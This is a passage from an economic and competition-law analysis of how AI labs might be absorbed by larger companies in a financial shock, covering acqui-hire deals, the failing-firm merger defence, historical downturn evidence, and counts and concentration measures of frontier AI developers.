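The labs that trained their own large models had the clearest money problems. Inflection had no obvious way to pay for its next models. One argument the CMA heard for the deal was that Microsoft had the money Inflection's team needed to continue. When Adept announced its deal, it said developing its own models would have required a lot of fundraising. Character.AI said it saw an advantage in making more use of other developers' models.

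Windsurf's team, by contrast, had two rich companies competing for it. OpenAI had negotiated for months to buy Windsurf for about $3 billion, according to Inc., before Google paid $2.4 billion for a licence and key staff without taking a stake. Groq had raised money at a valuation of $6.9 billion only three months before Nvidia agreed to pay nearly three times as much. Scale AI was also an established business with large customers. Less is publicly known about Covariant's finances.

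None of these companies had publicly defaulted on its debts. Even the weaker ones sold during a boom, when several large companies wanted AI researchers and could easily pay for them. The deals show how an incumbent can absorb a team quickly, but investors would probably receive less in a crash.

In a crash, an incumbent might not pay the lab. Microsoft argued to the regulator that hiring people from another company is a normal part of a competitive labour market. If the lab were about to miss payroll, an incumbent could wait for its researchers to apply for jobs and save most of the licence fee. The researchers could still do well, as long as at least two incumbents wanted them. A demand crash would be worse for them, because the incumbents might all stop hiring at once.

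### SpaceX, xAI and other deals of 2026

The largest absorption of an AI lab so far was SpaceX's full purchase of xAI, the developer of the Grok models, in February 2026. The share deal valued xAI at $250 billion. Elon Musk controlled both companies.

xAI had raised $20 billion a month earlier, so it could still get money from investors, but it was also spending very heavily on chips. The merger gave it access to SpaceX's other income and greater ability to borrow. Because this was a full purchase, SpaceX also took on xAI's data centres and obligations. Two of xAI's co-founders, Tony Wu and Jimmy Ba, left within two weeks, but the company continued to release new Grok models.

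SpaceX had no competing frontier lab, so the merger didn't reduce the number of independently controlled frontier developers. A rich company from another industry could therefore rescue a weak lab without causing consolidation, but few labs have an owner who also controls such a company.

Other deals in 2026 were much smaller. In May, Google DeepMind agreed to hire more than 20 researchers from Contextual AI, including its chief executive, and to license its technology. Reuters' *Google DeepMind hires staff from Contextual AI in licensing deal, source says* put the price at $80 million to $90 million, or less than $4.5 million per researcher. Contextual AI had raised $80 million in a single funding round in 2024, so its investors probably didn't make much money.

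Meta bought the start-up Conductor outright in November (Dina, 2026, *Meta buys Conductor, the AI coding app that runs agents in parallel*). Conductor's team joined Meta Superintelligence Labs, the division that develops Meta's models. Neither Contextual AI nor Conductor was a frontier developer.

### Job seekers in the 2020 downturn

In a recession, workers might avoid start-ups because they seem risky, or join them because established firms are hiring fewer people. Bernstein, Townsend and Xu (2020), in *Flight to Safety*, tested this with data from AngelList Talent, a recruitment site used mostly by start-ups and technology companies. They compared what people searched for before and after 13 March 2020, when the US government declared a national emergency over COVID-19.

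After that date, the average size of the companies people searched for rose by 29%, and job seekers became 20% more likely to look for companies with over 500 employees. The same individuals changed their searches, so the result wasn't simply due to different people joining the site. They also accepted lower salaries and considered more kinds of jobs and locations. The researchers found no such shift in the same months of 2019.

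Early-stage start-ups also received fewer applications for the same job advertisements, and most of the decline came from the best-qualified candidates. The published version, Bernstein, Townsend and Xu (2024), reports that new job seekers didn't make up for the loss and that hiring at less-established start-ups suffered. The researchers couldn't see who was hired, so they inferred the effect on hiring from how often companies asked to speak to applicants.

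This suggests that a financial shock would make it harder for small labs to recruit even before they ran out of money. The implication for OpenAI and Anthropic is less clear. They are far larger than an early-stage start-up, so they might look like safe employers to someone leaving a lab of 50 people. Anthropic might look particularly safe because it has several years of cash and shares that employees can eventually sell on the stock market. The study covers only a few months of an unusual recession, and AI researchers may have more job offers than the typical AngelList user.

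### Inventors in the Great Depression

The Depression offers evidence on a much longer downturn. *Financial Disruptions and the Organization of Innovation* (Babina, Bernstein and Mezzanotti, 2022) is a later version of *Crisis Innovation*, discussed earlier. It compares US counties where at least one bank suspended business between 1930 and 1933 with counties in the same state where none did. Before the crisis, independent patenting followed similar trends in both groups. Afterwards, it fell 13% more in the counties with bank suspensions, and the gap lasted for 70 years.

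This study is especially relevant to a shortage of money because independent patenting fell more where banks failed or farmland lost value, while local unemployment and falling retail sales didn't predict a significant decline. Over the long run, the decline was also larger in technologies whose industries rely heavily on outside finance.

Large firms in the affected counties increased their patenting, especially by young and inexperienced inventors. Those were the same kinds of people whose independent work had fallen most. New firms, however, patented less. The national totals show how much firms made up for the lost independent patents:

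| US patents | 1920s | 1930s | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent inventors | 227,000 | 133,000 | −41% |
| Firms | 156,000 | 172,000 | +10% |
| **Total** | **383,000** | **305,000** | **−20%** |

The rise in firms' patents made up for only about a sixth of the fall in independent patents. The Depression did not cause all of that fall, because research was already moving into firms as technology became more complex. Patent counts also overstate the loss, because independent inventors gave up more of their lower-quality inventions than of their better ones. In Chicago's county, total patents fell 29% from the 1920s to the 1930s, but the 1930s patents received 34% more citations in total from later inventors than the 1920s patents did.

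If AI followed this pattern, some researchers from failed labs would join large companies and others would stop doing frontier research. The 70-year gap also suggests that independent labs might not return when lending recovered. But independent inventors in the 1930s depended on wealthy people nearby, whereas a new AI lab can raise money from investors around the world. Only a much wider freeze would cut off its funding.

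### Researchers who went the other way

During the boom, many prominent researchers left large companies to found labs. Yann LeCun left Meta, where he had been chief AI scientist, and his new company raised about $1 billion in March 2026. Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's chief technology officer, founded Thinking Machines in 2025 and raised $2 billion within months.

Jeff Dean, Google's former chief scientist, and other senior Google employees founded Discovery Loop during the credit squeeze of late 2026. The company aims to speed up scientific research with AI. It had raised $1.2 billion in its first funding round and hired 43 people, according to a *Financial Times* report relayed by AIAIAI.FYI's *Startups*.

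These cases show that famous researchers could still raise money in a mild squeeze. They are consistent with the evidence from 2020, which is about people looking for jobs. Dean can attract investors in a bad year because of his record, but a less well-known researcher deciding whether to join him has to consider what happens if the next funding round fails. Even $1.2 billion would probably pay for at most one next-generation frontier training run.

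New labs can also lose their founders to richer companies, even if they refuse to be sold. Barret Zoph and Luke Metz, who helped found Thinking Machines, returned to OpenAI in January 2026. According to Inc., Meta tried to buy Safe Superintelligence in 2025 and, when its co-founder Ilya Sutskever apparently refused, planned to hire its chief executive, Daniel Gross, instead.

### Did the absorbed teams keep working on frontier models?

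Some researchers from absorbed labs continued frontier work, depending largely on what the buyer needed. Noam Shazeer, a founder of Character.AI, became a technical lead of Google's Gemini models soon after he rejoined Google. Google already had a frontier programme and its own chips, so he could start work on the next model almost at once.

Alexandr Wang of Scale AI went to lead Meta's superintelligence group, which has since released the Muse models. His move is a less clear example of a lab absorbing a frontier researcher, because Scale AI had mainly supplied data to other developers. The Windsurf team went to Google DeepMind to work on AI agents that write software.

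Inflection's team took longer to return to large models. Microsoft told the CMA that the employees it hired from Inflection were working only on Microsoft's AI projects, mostly Copilot. Microsoft AI didn't preview its first large in-house language model until August 2025, 17 months after the deal. In late 2026, Microsoft still depended on OpenAI for its most capable models. Microsoft could afford to train a frontier model sooner, but it had less reason to do so while it could use OpenAI's, and its contract with OpenAI limited its work on the most advanced systems until the companies revised it in October 2025.

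Amazon first assigned Adept's former chief executive, David Luan, to a lab working on AI agents, and Covariant's founders to robotics. In December 2025 it put one of those founders, Pieter Abbeel, in charge of its frontier-model research. His move suggests that researchers can return to frontier work after time on other projects, although the buyer decides when they return.

The companies left behind mostly gave up on frontier models. Inflection and Adept concentrated on business products, and Character.AI on its chatbot. A lab could therefore survive a financial shock and keep its customers, but lose the people who could have built its next frontier model.

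## Would competition law allow a rescue merger?

An incumbent that bought a failing lab, instead of hiring its team, would have to get the deal past competition authorities. US law forbids purchases that may substantially lessen competition. Companies must report large deals in advance to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Department of Justice. One of the two agencies then usually has 30 days to let the deal proceed or demand more documents. To block the deal, the agency has to persuade a judge. The European Commission and Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can block a merger themselves, although the companies can appeal.

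All these authorities compare what would probably happen with and without the merger. They usually start with market shares. US agencies presume that a merger is harmful if it leaves a market too concentrated, and PYMNTS's *New DOJ-FTC Merger Guidelines* notes that a merger between two of seven equally large companies would trigger that presumption. Google would probably face the same presumption if it tried to buy OpenAI, but it could try to overcome it by arguing that OpenAI was a failing firm.

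### Three tests for a failing firm

The failing-firm defence rests on the idea that a merger does not harm competition if the company being bought would soon have disappeared anyway. The leading case is the US Supreme Court's *Citizen Publishing Co. v. United States* (1969). The two daily newspapers in Tucson, Arizona, had fixed prices and pooled their profits since 1940, and the owners of one bought the other in 1965. The defendants argued that one paper was failing in 1940. The Court rejected the defence because there was no evidence that that paper's owners had been thinking of closing or selling it. It also put the burden of proof on the companies that want to merge.

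The 2023 Merger Guidelines, which the FTC and the Department of Justice wrote together, apply three tests from that ruling. The US Department of Justice's *Rebuttal Evidence Showing That No Substantial Lessening of Competition Is Threatened* gives the official text:

1. **Imminent failure.** The company must face a "grave probability of a business failure". The agencies look for signs that it will soon be unable to pay what it owes. Losses or falling sales are not enough.
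2. **No prospect of reorganisation.** The company must have little or no chance of recovering through bankruptcy. The agencies want evidence that it has tried to settle its debts with creditors.
3. **No less harmful buyer.** The company must have searched in good faith for other buyers and found none that would do less damage to competition. Any offer above liquidation value counts as a reasonable alternative. Liquidation value is the most that the assets would fetch outside the market in question.

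These guidelines still apply. Both agencies confirmed them in February 2025, as WilmerHale's *Here to Stay?* (2025) reported, and the FTC used them in a hospital case in September 2026.

In that case, Fairfield Medical Center in Ohio was losing money and agreed to join OhioHealth, a larger competitor. The FTC doubted that Fairfield had looked hard enough for other buyers and asked it to search again. Fairfield then received several offers and chose Adena Health, which had no hospital in the area. Ferguson and Meador (2026), in *Statement of Chairman Andrew N. Ferguson*, warned that "financial distress is not a blank check" for harmful mergers. They want a seller to approach all potential buyers, give them enough time and equal information, and deal with them in good faith. If a less harmful buyer makes an acceptable offer, the seller can't choose a more harmful one just because it pays more.

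### The argument from future weakness

A company that fails these tests can still argue that its past sales overstate its future strength. This argument comes from *United States v. General Dynamics* (1974), in which the Supreme Court allowed a merger between coal producers. One of them had a large share of past sales but had promised most of its remaining coal to existing customers, so it could compete for few new contracts.

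*Epic Fail* (Fishkin, Rafkin and Kuykendall, 2020) advises merging companies to focus on evidence about competition instead of the failing-firm defence, which it calls "stale and unsatisfying". For example, a federal judge allowed T-Mobile to buy Sprint, a rival mobile network, in 2020 even though Sprint didn't qualify as a failing firm. The judge did so partly because Sprint was struggling to pay for a competitive network.

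The argument suits an AI lab fairly well. Anthropic's reliance on recent models suggests that a lab that could no longer afford to train new ones might quickly lose most of its customers, whatever its market share today. But a lab can recover if a new investor pays for chips, whereas a mine can't replace its coal. The agencies also resist arguments based only on financial weakness, because such arguments could be used to justify almost any merger with a company in a bad year.

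### Europe and Britain

The European Commission's 2004 guidelines similarly require that, without the merger, the company would soon have to leave the market because of its financial problems and its assets would inevitably leave with it. There must also be no alternative purchase that is less harmful to competition. The CMA asks whether the company would probably have left the market without the merger, and then whether a buyer less harmful to competition would have taken the company or its assets.

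In 2011 the Commission stopped Aegean from buying Olympic Air because together the two Greek airlines would have controlled more than 90% of domestic air travel in Greece. In 2013, after several years of economic crisis, it allowed the purchase. Olympic was by then close to shutting down, and no other credible buyer had appeared.

A British case is a closer parallel to an AI lab with a rich backer. In 2019, Amazon led a $575 million investment round in Deliveroo, a food-delivery company. When restaurants closed in the spring of 2020, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) provisionally accepted that Deliveroo would fail without the money. Deliveroo recovered within weeks, and the CMA withdrew that finding in June. It still approved the investment in August, because it judged Amazon's 16% stake too small to harm competition much.

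The EU test is unlikely to get much easier. The Commission's April 2026 draft guidelines keep strict conditions for failing firms, according to Gleiss Lutz's *Draft new EU merger guidelines*. They include an "innovation shield" for some deals involving small innovative companies, as Van Bael & Bellis' *European Commission issues new draft merger control guidelines, launches public consultation* (2026) explains, but OpenAI and Anthropic are not small. The draft is also meant to tighten the rules for purchases by dominant companies, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *New Draft EC Merger Guidelines* (2026). Sofokleousin.gr's *Πράσινο φως σε μεγάλες συγχωνεύσεις στην ΕΕ* (2026) reported on 4 December that the EU was preparing to approve the revision early the following week.

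### A lab with one year of cash

Suppose an independent frontier lab has $40 billion in cash and burns $40 billion a year. Its largest cloud supplier also develops frontier models, as Google does, and offers $150 billion for the lab. An investment fund that owns no AI developer offers $20 billion.

The lab would struggle to prove it was about to fail. It can pay its bills for a year, and much of its spending is on research it could cut. Serving existing customers might be profitable. An American agency could reasonably conclude that the lab would survive as a smaller company. It would no longer be at the frontier, but that supports the argument from future weakness more than the failing-firm defence.

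Take-or-pay commitments make the lab more likely to fail, but it owes many of those payments to the supplier that wants to buy it. That supplier could postpone the bills and keep the lab in business, or insist on payment and push it towards default. A competition authority would want to know whether the lab was failing mainly because the supplier refused to wait for payment.

Bankruptcy might also save the lab, because a court could let it drop computing contracts it no longer needed, which could remove a large part of its costs. The lab's best reply is that its researchers would leave before it finished reorganising. Without its leading researchers, it may have little left to reorganise.

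The fund's offer would probably defeat the failing-firm defence by itself. The lab's models and technical knowledge are worth very little outside the AI industry, and it rents most of its chips. If its assets would fetch $5 billion from buyers in other industries, the fund's $20 billion offer is well above liquidation value. The lab's shareholders would lose $130 billion by taking the fund's lower offer, but US agencies don't accept that as a reason to sell to a competitor.

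Without the fund, another company, such as Meta, might still license the lab's models and hire its researchers. Heyer and Kimmel (2009) argue in *Merger Review of Firms in Financial Distress* that "exiting assets defense" would be a more accurate name for the failing-firm defence, because what matters is whether the assets would stop competing. If Meta or a new start-up put the models and researchers to work, those assets would still be competing after the lab closed. Job offers from Meta wouldn't count as an offer for the company, but they would weaken any claim that the lab's team would be lost to frontier AI.

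The supplier's chances would improve if no acceptable buyer came forward, which is most likely in a demand crash.

### If the supplier has no frontier model

Amazon and Microsoft depend on other developers for the most capable models they sell. If one of them bought one of those developers, the number of frontier models on the market wouldn't fall immediately, and the buyer might not need the failing-firm defence. The main worries would be that the buyer would give its new lab better access to chips than rival labs, or stop rival clouds from selling the lab's models.

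Authorities can address such worries by attaching conditions to a merger. Greenberg Traurig's *Competition Currents* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the FTC proposed to let Publicis, an advertising group, buy the data company LiveRamp for about $2.2 billion, subject to limits on Publicis's conduct. LiveRamp supplies services that Publicis's competitors may need, much as a cloud company supplies chips to labs that compete with its own. The FTC could require the cloud company to keep renting chips to other labs on fair terms.

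Europe might be less willing to approve the purchase. In September 2026 the EU's General Court upheld the Commission's decision to stop Booking, the hotel reservation company, from buying the flight agency eTraveli, although the two hardly overlapped. Mondaq's *Booking/Etraveli* (2026) explains that the Commission can block a deal that preserves an already low level of competition, without showing that competition would get measurably worse. A cloud company would face this risk mainly if the Commission considered it dominant, as Booking was in hotel reservations.

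### Why speed favours the supplier

The lab's cloud supplier can make a serious offer sooner than most other bidders because it already runs the lab's models on its chips and may know more about the lab's computing needs than anyone else outside the company. Another bidder has to inspect the technology, study the contracts, and work out whether the models would run well on different chips. The supplier can also lend the lab computing capacity while the authorities review the deal.

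A lab that is running out of money would take a risk by negotiating only with the supplier. In 2017 a US court rejected the failing-firm defence in a merger of two nuclear-waste companies because the seller had "essentially engaged in a single bidder process" (quoted by Ferguson and Meador). The seller had also accepted terms that prevented it from considering other offers.

A proper search for a buyer takes time. Fairfield started looking in the autumn of 2024, and more than nine months passed between the announcements of its deal with OhioHealth and its sale to Adena. In nine months, the hypothetical lab would spend $30 billion of its $40 billion. It might also lose researchers who didn't want to wait to find out who would own it.

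Authorities can review a merger faster if they choose. Since July 2026, the Department of Justice has sometimes asked merging companies for a small set of important documents first, according to Legal 500's *US M&A Activity* (2026). The first stage of US review also lasts 15 days instead of 30 for a sale in bankruptcy.

Authorities can also reduce the supplier's advantage without blocking its offer. Mondaq's *Antitrust Agency Insights* (2026) describes how the FTC handled a Texas hospital group's attempt to buy its only independent local competitor. The FTC required that another hospital group get a chance to inspect the competitor and buy it on set terms. When that group declined, the FTC closed its investigation. An authority could let a second cloud company examine a failing lab in the same way, if the lab started looking for a buyer while it still had several months of cash.

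### Decisions on AI partnerships and hiring deals

Authorities have mostly allowed incumbents to invest in AI labs and hire their teams:

| Date | Authority | Deal | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | CMA | Microsoft and Inflection | A merger, but cleared |
| September 2024 | CMA | Amazon and Anthropic | Not large enough in Britain to investigate further |
| November 2024 | CMA | Google and Anthropic | Not a merger, because Google had not gained enough influence |
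| March 2025 | CMA | Microsoft and OpenAI | Not a merger, because Microsoft had influence but not control |
| March 2025 | US Department of Justice | Google's stakes in AI companies | Dropped its demand that Google sell them |

The Inflection decision matters most for a future rescue. The CMA decided that a team, its know-how and a licence to the technology could amount to a business, even though Microsoft bought no shares. It cleared the deal because Inflection was a weak competitor. If Google hired most of Anthropic's researchers in the same way, the CMA could treat that as a merger and would find it much harder to conclude that the deal did little harm to competition.

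The European Commission also thought the Inflection deal was a merger, but it was too small for automatic EU review. Seven countries had asked the Commission to examine it anyway. They withdrew their requests in September 2024, after the EU's highest court ruled that countries couldn't refer deals they had no power to review themselves. Several countries can still call in small deals for review, and authorities can examine a dominant company's purchase after it has happened, according to Legal 500's *EU And UK Merger Control Trends Point To Greater Flexibility, Continued Scrutiny* (2026).

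In January 2025, FTC staff published a report on Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and on Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. They found that the cloud companies had varying rights to consultation, control or exclusivity, and that the labs had to spend much of the investment on their partners' cloud services. They warned that such partnerships could make it harder for labs to switch suppliers and could give the cloud companies sensitive information. The report did not accuse any of the companies of breaking the law.

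The Department of Justice's decision two months later shows how a lab's need for money can influence a competition authority. The department had wanted Google to sell its stakes in AI companies as part of a case about Google's dominance of internet search. Anthropic objected that a forced sale would hurt its ability to compete. The department then asked only for advance notice of Google's future AI investments, because it feared that a ban could have unintended effects.

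During the first half of 2026, US agencies cleared or declined to challenge several large technology and AI deals, according to Mondaq's *Antitrust & Competition Technology 1H 2026 Update* (2026). They also signalled that they were watching deals that combine hiring with licences. Until they act against those deals, they remain an easier way to absorb an American lab than a merger, because companies generally don't have to report a non-exclusive licence in advance and employees don't need an agency's permission to change jobs.

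The EU draft guidelines may make hiring deals riskier. BLOMSTEIN's *Draft merger guidelines out* (2026) notes that the Commission could object to a merger because it leaves specialised workers with fewer possible employers. This concern could apply to frontier AI researchers, who are highly specialised, but the Commission would still have to establish that a hiring deal was a merger.

### Should authorities be more lenient in a crisis?

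Supporters of leniency can argue that if an authority spends nine months looking for an ideal buyer, the lab may fail and its team may scatter. The market would then lose a competitor anyway, along with some of the lab's research.

Governments have sometimes put the survival of struggling firms ahead of competition. In 1970 Congress passed a law that let struggling newspapers share their business operations, softening the effect of the *Citizen Publishing* ruling. In 2008 the British government let Lloyds TSB buy HBOS, a bank close to collapse, because ministers feared for the whole banking system. The competition regulator had warned that customers could suffer. HBOS's bad loans helped push Lloyds into needing a rescue too, and the state ended up with about 43% of the combined bank. An incumbent that bought OpenAI outright would face a similar danger from the lab's compute commitments.

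Heyer and Kimmel, who were economists at the Department of Justice, wrote during that financial crisis that the ordinary tests should still apply. More companies would pass them in a recession because more would be failing. They also considered a company that says it can't invest because credit markets have frozen. A competitor willing to buy the company probably expects its troubles to be temporary, and lenders or other buyers might think so too. The company deserves an exception mainly if only this buyer can make it healthy again.

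Companies can also exaggerate how close they are to collapse. Mondaq reports that US officials have become sceptical after several "miraculous recoveries", in which firms that had called themselves failing survived after their mergers fell through. Leniency also does lasting harm if mergers reduce innovation. Barbini and Renié (2026) say in *Too lenient EU merger control has led to less innovation* that mergers have done so on average. They write for a European consumer organisation, and an average over many industries may not hold for frontier AI.

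The choice depends on how likely the lab is to survive and how much would be lost if it didn't. Let *V* be the value of keeping the lab as an independent competitor, and *L* the extra loss if it collapses instead of joining the buyer. Blocking the merger is better on average if:

chance of survival > *L* ÷ (*V* + *L*)

If other companies would quickly hire the lab's researchers and use its chips, *L* might be a quarter of *V*. The threshold would then be 20%, so blocking the merger would make sense even if the lab had only a 25% chance of surviving. If a collapse would scatter the team and leave the chips idle, *L* might be three times *V*, and the threshold would rise to 75%. The case for leniency is therefore much stronger in a demand crash than in a squeeze like that of 2026, when several companies were still competing for AI researchers.

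An authority could also consider alternatives to a full merger or a collapse. It could ask why the supplier needs to own the lab when the supplier could instead buy non-voting shares, as most of Anthropic's strategic investors did in November, or let the lab pay for its computing later. A supplier might refuse such terms if the lab had no other source of money, but it would have a good reason to accept them if the authority had already ruled out a full purchase.

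## How many developers are at the frontier, and how many could remain?

A competition authority judging a rescue merger has to know how many frontier developers would be left afterwards. In June 2026 there were two or nine, depending on how far behind the best model a developer could be and still count. There are four main ways to draw the line:

| Rule | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute above a fixed threshold | More than 10²⁵ operations | The threshold gets easier to reach every year |
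| Training compute within a set factor of the largest run | At least a tenth of the largest run | Many developers don't disclose their compute |
| Capability close to that of the best model | At most six months behind | The cut-off is arbitrary and rankings change quickly |
| Independent control | Each owner counts once | It needs another rule to decide which models are good enough |

### Why a fixed threshold catches more models every year

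The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. That was close to the frontier in 2023, when the largest training run, for Google's Gemini Ultra, used about 5 × 10²⁵. If the largest run has grown fivefold a year since then, it was more than 600 times the threshold by 2026. Better chips have also cut the hardware cost of a run at the threshold by about 70% in three years. A company can therefore cross the threshold without getting any closer to the leaders.

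Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many models two of these rules would capture, with 90% ranges in brackets:

| | 2023 (actual) | 2026 (forecast) | 2028 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All models so far above 10²⁵ operations | 4 | 77 (51–119) | 165 (103–306) |
| That year's new models within a factor of ten of the largest run | 11 | 15 (6–29) | 15 (7–35) |

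The first row is a running total, so it could not fall even if most of the developers closed. The second row counts models, and one developer can release several, so it doesn't necessarily show steady competition. Kumar and Manning also assume that more developers will join the largest training runs, citing newcomers such as xAI, Inflection and Mistral, but Microsoft had hired almost all of Inflection's team a year before the paper came out.

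Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* defines a frontier model as one that was in the top 10 by training compute when it was released, though Epoch AI has also used the top 5. Neither definition can show consolidation, because there will always be a top 10 or top 5, even if one company trained every model in it.

The largest run's share of all training compute is a better clue. In Kumar and Manning's data, GPT-3 used 46% of the training compute for 2020, which left room for only one other run as large. Gemini Ultra used about 37% in 2023, which also left room for only one other. By 2024 the largest run's share was about 10%, which left room for about nine others, although the records for that year were probably incomplete.

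### What closed developers don't disclose

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google mostly sell access to closed models and rarely publish their training compute. It is easier to estimate for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Epoch AI's table of model scores gives no compute figure for Claude Fable 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro or GPT-5.5, but it has estimates for some others:

| Model | Estimated training compute | Capability score |
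|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 (xAI, July 2025) | 50 × 10²⁵ | 147.1 |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI, August 2025) | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 150.0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (April 2026) | 0.97 × 10²⁵ | 149.7 |

Epoch calls the first two estimates speculative. If they are roughly right, Grok 4 used more than seven times as much compute as GPT-5 and still scored lower. Eight months after GPT-5, DeepSeek nearly matched it with about a seventh of GPT-5's compute, just under the EU threshold. A rule based on compute would rank Grok 4 first, though it is the weakest of the three models, and could exclude one of China's leading developers.

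When lesser-known developers don't disclose their compute, Epoch AI looks for models that score at least as well as the weakest ones known to exceed 10²⁵ operations. This method gets less reliable over time, because better algorithms let smaller runs reach the same scores.

### Two developers or nine?

Capability is easier to observe. Epoch's Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one score, on a scale where GPT-5 gets 150. The best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI, so each point is worth a little under a month. These were the best scores of nine developers in June 2026:

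| Developer | Best score | Months behind the leader |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 161.3 | 0 |
| Anthropic | 161.0 | 0.2 |
| Google | 155.1 | 5 |
| Meta | 154.6 | 6 |
| Alibaba | 153.2 | 7 |
| Z.ai | 152.7 | 7 |
| Moonshot | 151.4 | 8 |
| DeepSeek | 149.7 | 10 |
| SpaceX (xAI) | 148.9 | 11 |

Two developers were within three months of the leader, four within six months, seven within nine months and all nine within a year. The margins of error are wide. Meta's 90% range, for example, runs from 151.1 to 162.4. The Chinese developers may also be further behind than they look, since Epoch AI has some evidence that developers of open-weight models tune them more heavily to benchmarks.

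The ranking can also change within weeks. In early June, only OpenAI and Anthropic had a model above 50 on the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking company. By mid-July, Moonshot, SpaceX, Z.ai and Meta had joined them, according to Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026). Google was not among the six, but it was back in the top three by the end of September, and its Gemini 4 Carbon then took first place on a new version of the index (Artificial Analysis 2026). An authority that had counted in July would have left out Google, which led in October. A count based on each developer's best model from the past six months or year would be more stable.

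### The list in late 2026

Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* ranks models on realistic work tasks from 44 occupations. Judges compare two models' work without knowing which model produced which, and the benchmark converts their choices into Elo ratings, as in chess. In late November, Anthropic had the highest rating, at 1866, but Meta and Moonshot were within the margin of error. Google was 133 points behind Anthropic, which means judges would prefer Anthropic's work about 68% of the time.

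| Developer | Who controls it | Recent evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Alphabet | First on the overall index in October |
| OpenAI | Independent | Second on the overall index in November |
| Anthropic | Independent | First on work tasks in November |
| Meta | Incumbent | Second on work tasks |
| Moonshot (China) | Independent | Third on work tasks |
| Alibaba (China) | Large technology company | Fourth on work tasks |
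| DeepSeek (China) | Independent | Fifth on work tasks |
| Z.ai (China) | Independent | One of the two best open-weight models in September |
| SpaceX | Elon Musk | Fourth on the overall index in July |

That makes seven developers with evidence from October or November, and nine with Z.ai and SpaceX. OpenAI had no model in the top 15 on work tasks, either because its models do worse on them or because Artificial Analysis hadn't tested the newest one. A looser rule would add MiniMax, another Chinese developer, whose best model tied with DeepSeek's in June, according to Artificial Analysis (2026).

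The frontier has become more crowded since 2023. GPT-4 led Epoch's index for about a year after its release in March 2023, and no later model has led for much more than three months. On Artificial Analysis' index, one or two labs at a time held the frontier for most of the time from late 2022 to June 2026. In its review of 2025, Artificial Analysis (2026) found no consolidation and reported that competition had intensified.

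### How concentrated are compute and revenue?

Counting developers gives a small lab the same weight as a giant one. Competition authorities therefore also use the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of companies' percentage market shares. One company with the whole market scores 10,000, and five equal companies score 2,000. US agencies treat a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

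Epoch AI estimated how much compute five American developers were using at the end of 2025, measured in equivalents of Nvidia's H100 chip:

| Developer | Compute, million H100 equivalents | Share of the five | Share squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 28.4% | 809 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 25.8% | 668 |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 19.4% | 377 |
| Meta | 1.00 | 16.3% | 264 |
| SpaceX | 0.62 | 10.0% | 101 |
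| **Total** | **6.13** | **100%** | **2,219** |

About four and a half companies of equal size would produce an index of 2,219. The estimate for Google DeepMind is especially uncertain, but using the top of Epoch's range, 2.5 million, would raise the index only to about 2,450.

The choice of companies affects the index more. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) counts the leading Chinese labs as frontier developers but doesn't yet estimate their compute, and adding them would lower the index. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) put the world's working AI compute at about 16 million H100 equivalents. Measured against that total, the five developers contribute only about 325 points, because others had most of the compute.

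But OpenAI and Anthropic were quickly increasing their share of the world's compute. In an example from Epoch AI, the two start with 20% and quadruple their compute each year while the world's total triples. Their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% in five. So compute was starting to concentrate even as capability spread to more developers.

Revenue is more concentrated than compute. China's six leading AI companies together earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. If the six earned $2.7 billion in the third quarter, alongside Anthropic's $17 billion and OpenAI's $10 billion, the index for all eight would be about 4,400, the same as for a market with little more than two equal companies. This calculation excludes Google, Meta and SpaceX, whose AI revenue is hard to separate from the rest of their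 business.

### How a merger changes the count

A merger can reduce the number of developers without removing any model from sale. If Google bought Anthropic, customers could still use Claude, but there would be eight separately controlled developers instead of nine, and the compute index would rise by about 1,000 points, to 3,220. If Amazon bought Anthropic, the industry would have one fewer independent lab, but neither number would change, because Amazon has no comparable model and isn't on the list.

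Open-weight models can remain in use after their developers close. If Moonshot closed, people could keep running the Kimi models they had downloaded, but nobody would be funding the development of the next version.

### Who would remain after each shock?

The table below gives rough judgements that start from the nine listed developers and assume that a shock also reaches Chinese lenders and investors. The last row counts separately controlled developers that would still be near the frontier.

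| Developer | Weak-borrower squeeze | Two-year funding freeze | Two-year demand crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Stays | Stays | Stays |
| Meta | Stays | Stays | Might cut back and fall behind |
| Alibaba | Stays | Stays | Might cut back and fall behind |
| Anthropic | Stays independent | Stays independent | Probably stays independent |
| OpenAI | Stays independent | May need a parent | Probably needs a parent |
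| SpaceX | Stays | Might fall behind | Might fall behind |
| DeepSeek | Stays independent | Uncertain | Uncertain |
| Moonshot and Z.ai | Probably stay independent | Probably need a rich backer | Probably need a parent |
| **Likely number left** | **8–9** | **6–8** | **3–6** |

A squeeze on weak borrowers would mainly change who owns the chips. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle already own more than 70% of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI. If they bought failed neoclouds, OpenAI and Anthropic would have fewer companies to rent compute from, but the number of developers would hardly change.

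OpenAI would run out of cash during a two-year funding freeze if its sales stopped growing and it didn't cut its spending. If Microsoft then took it over, the number of frontier developers would stay the same, because Microsoft isn't on the list, but a takeover by Meta, which is, would reduce the number by one. Anthropic has enough cash to stay independent through the freeze, provided its suppliers can still deliver the chips.

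If money became scarce, SpaceX could survive by renting out more of its chips, which would help it pay its debts but leave fewer for training Grok. In 2026 it agreed to rent Anthropic its whole Colossus 1 data centre, which has about 300,000 H100 equivalents, or roughly half the compute SpaceX was using at the end of 2025. It was also planning to expand Colossus 2 to about 1.4 million H100 equivalents.

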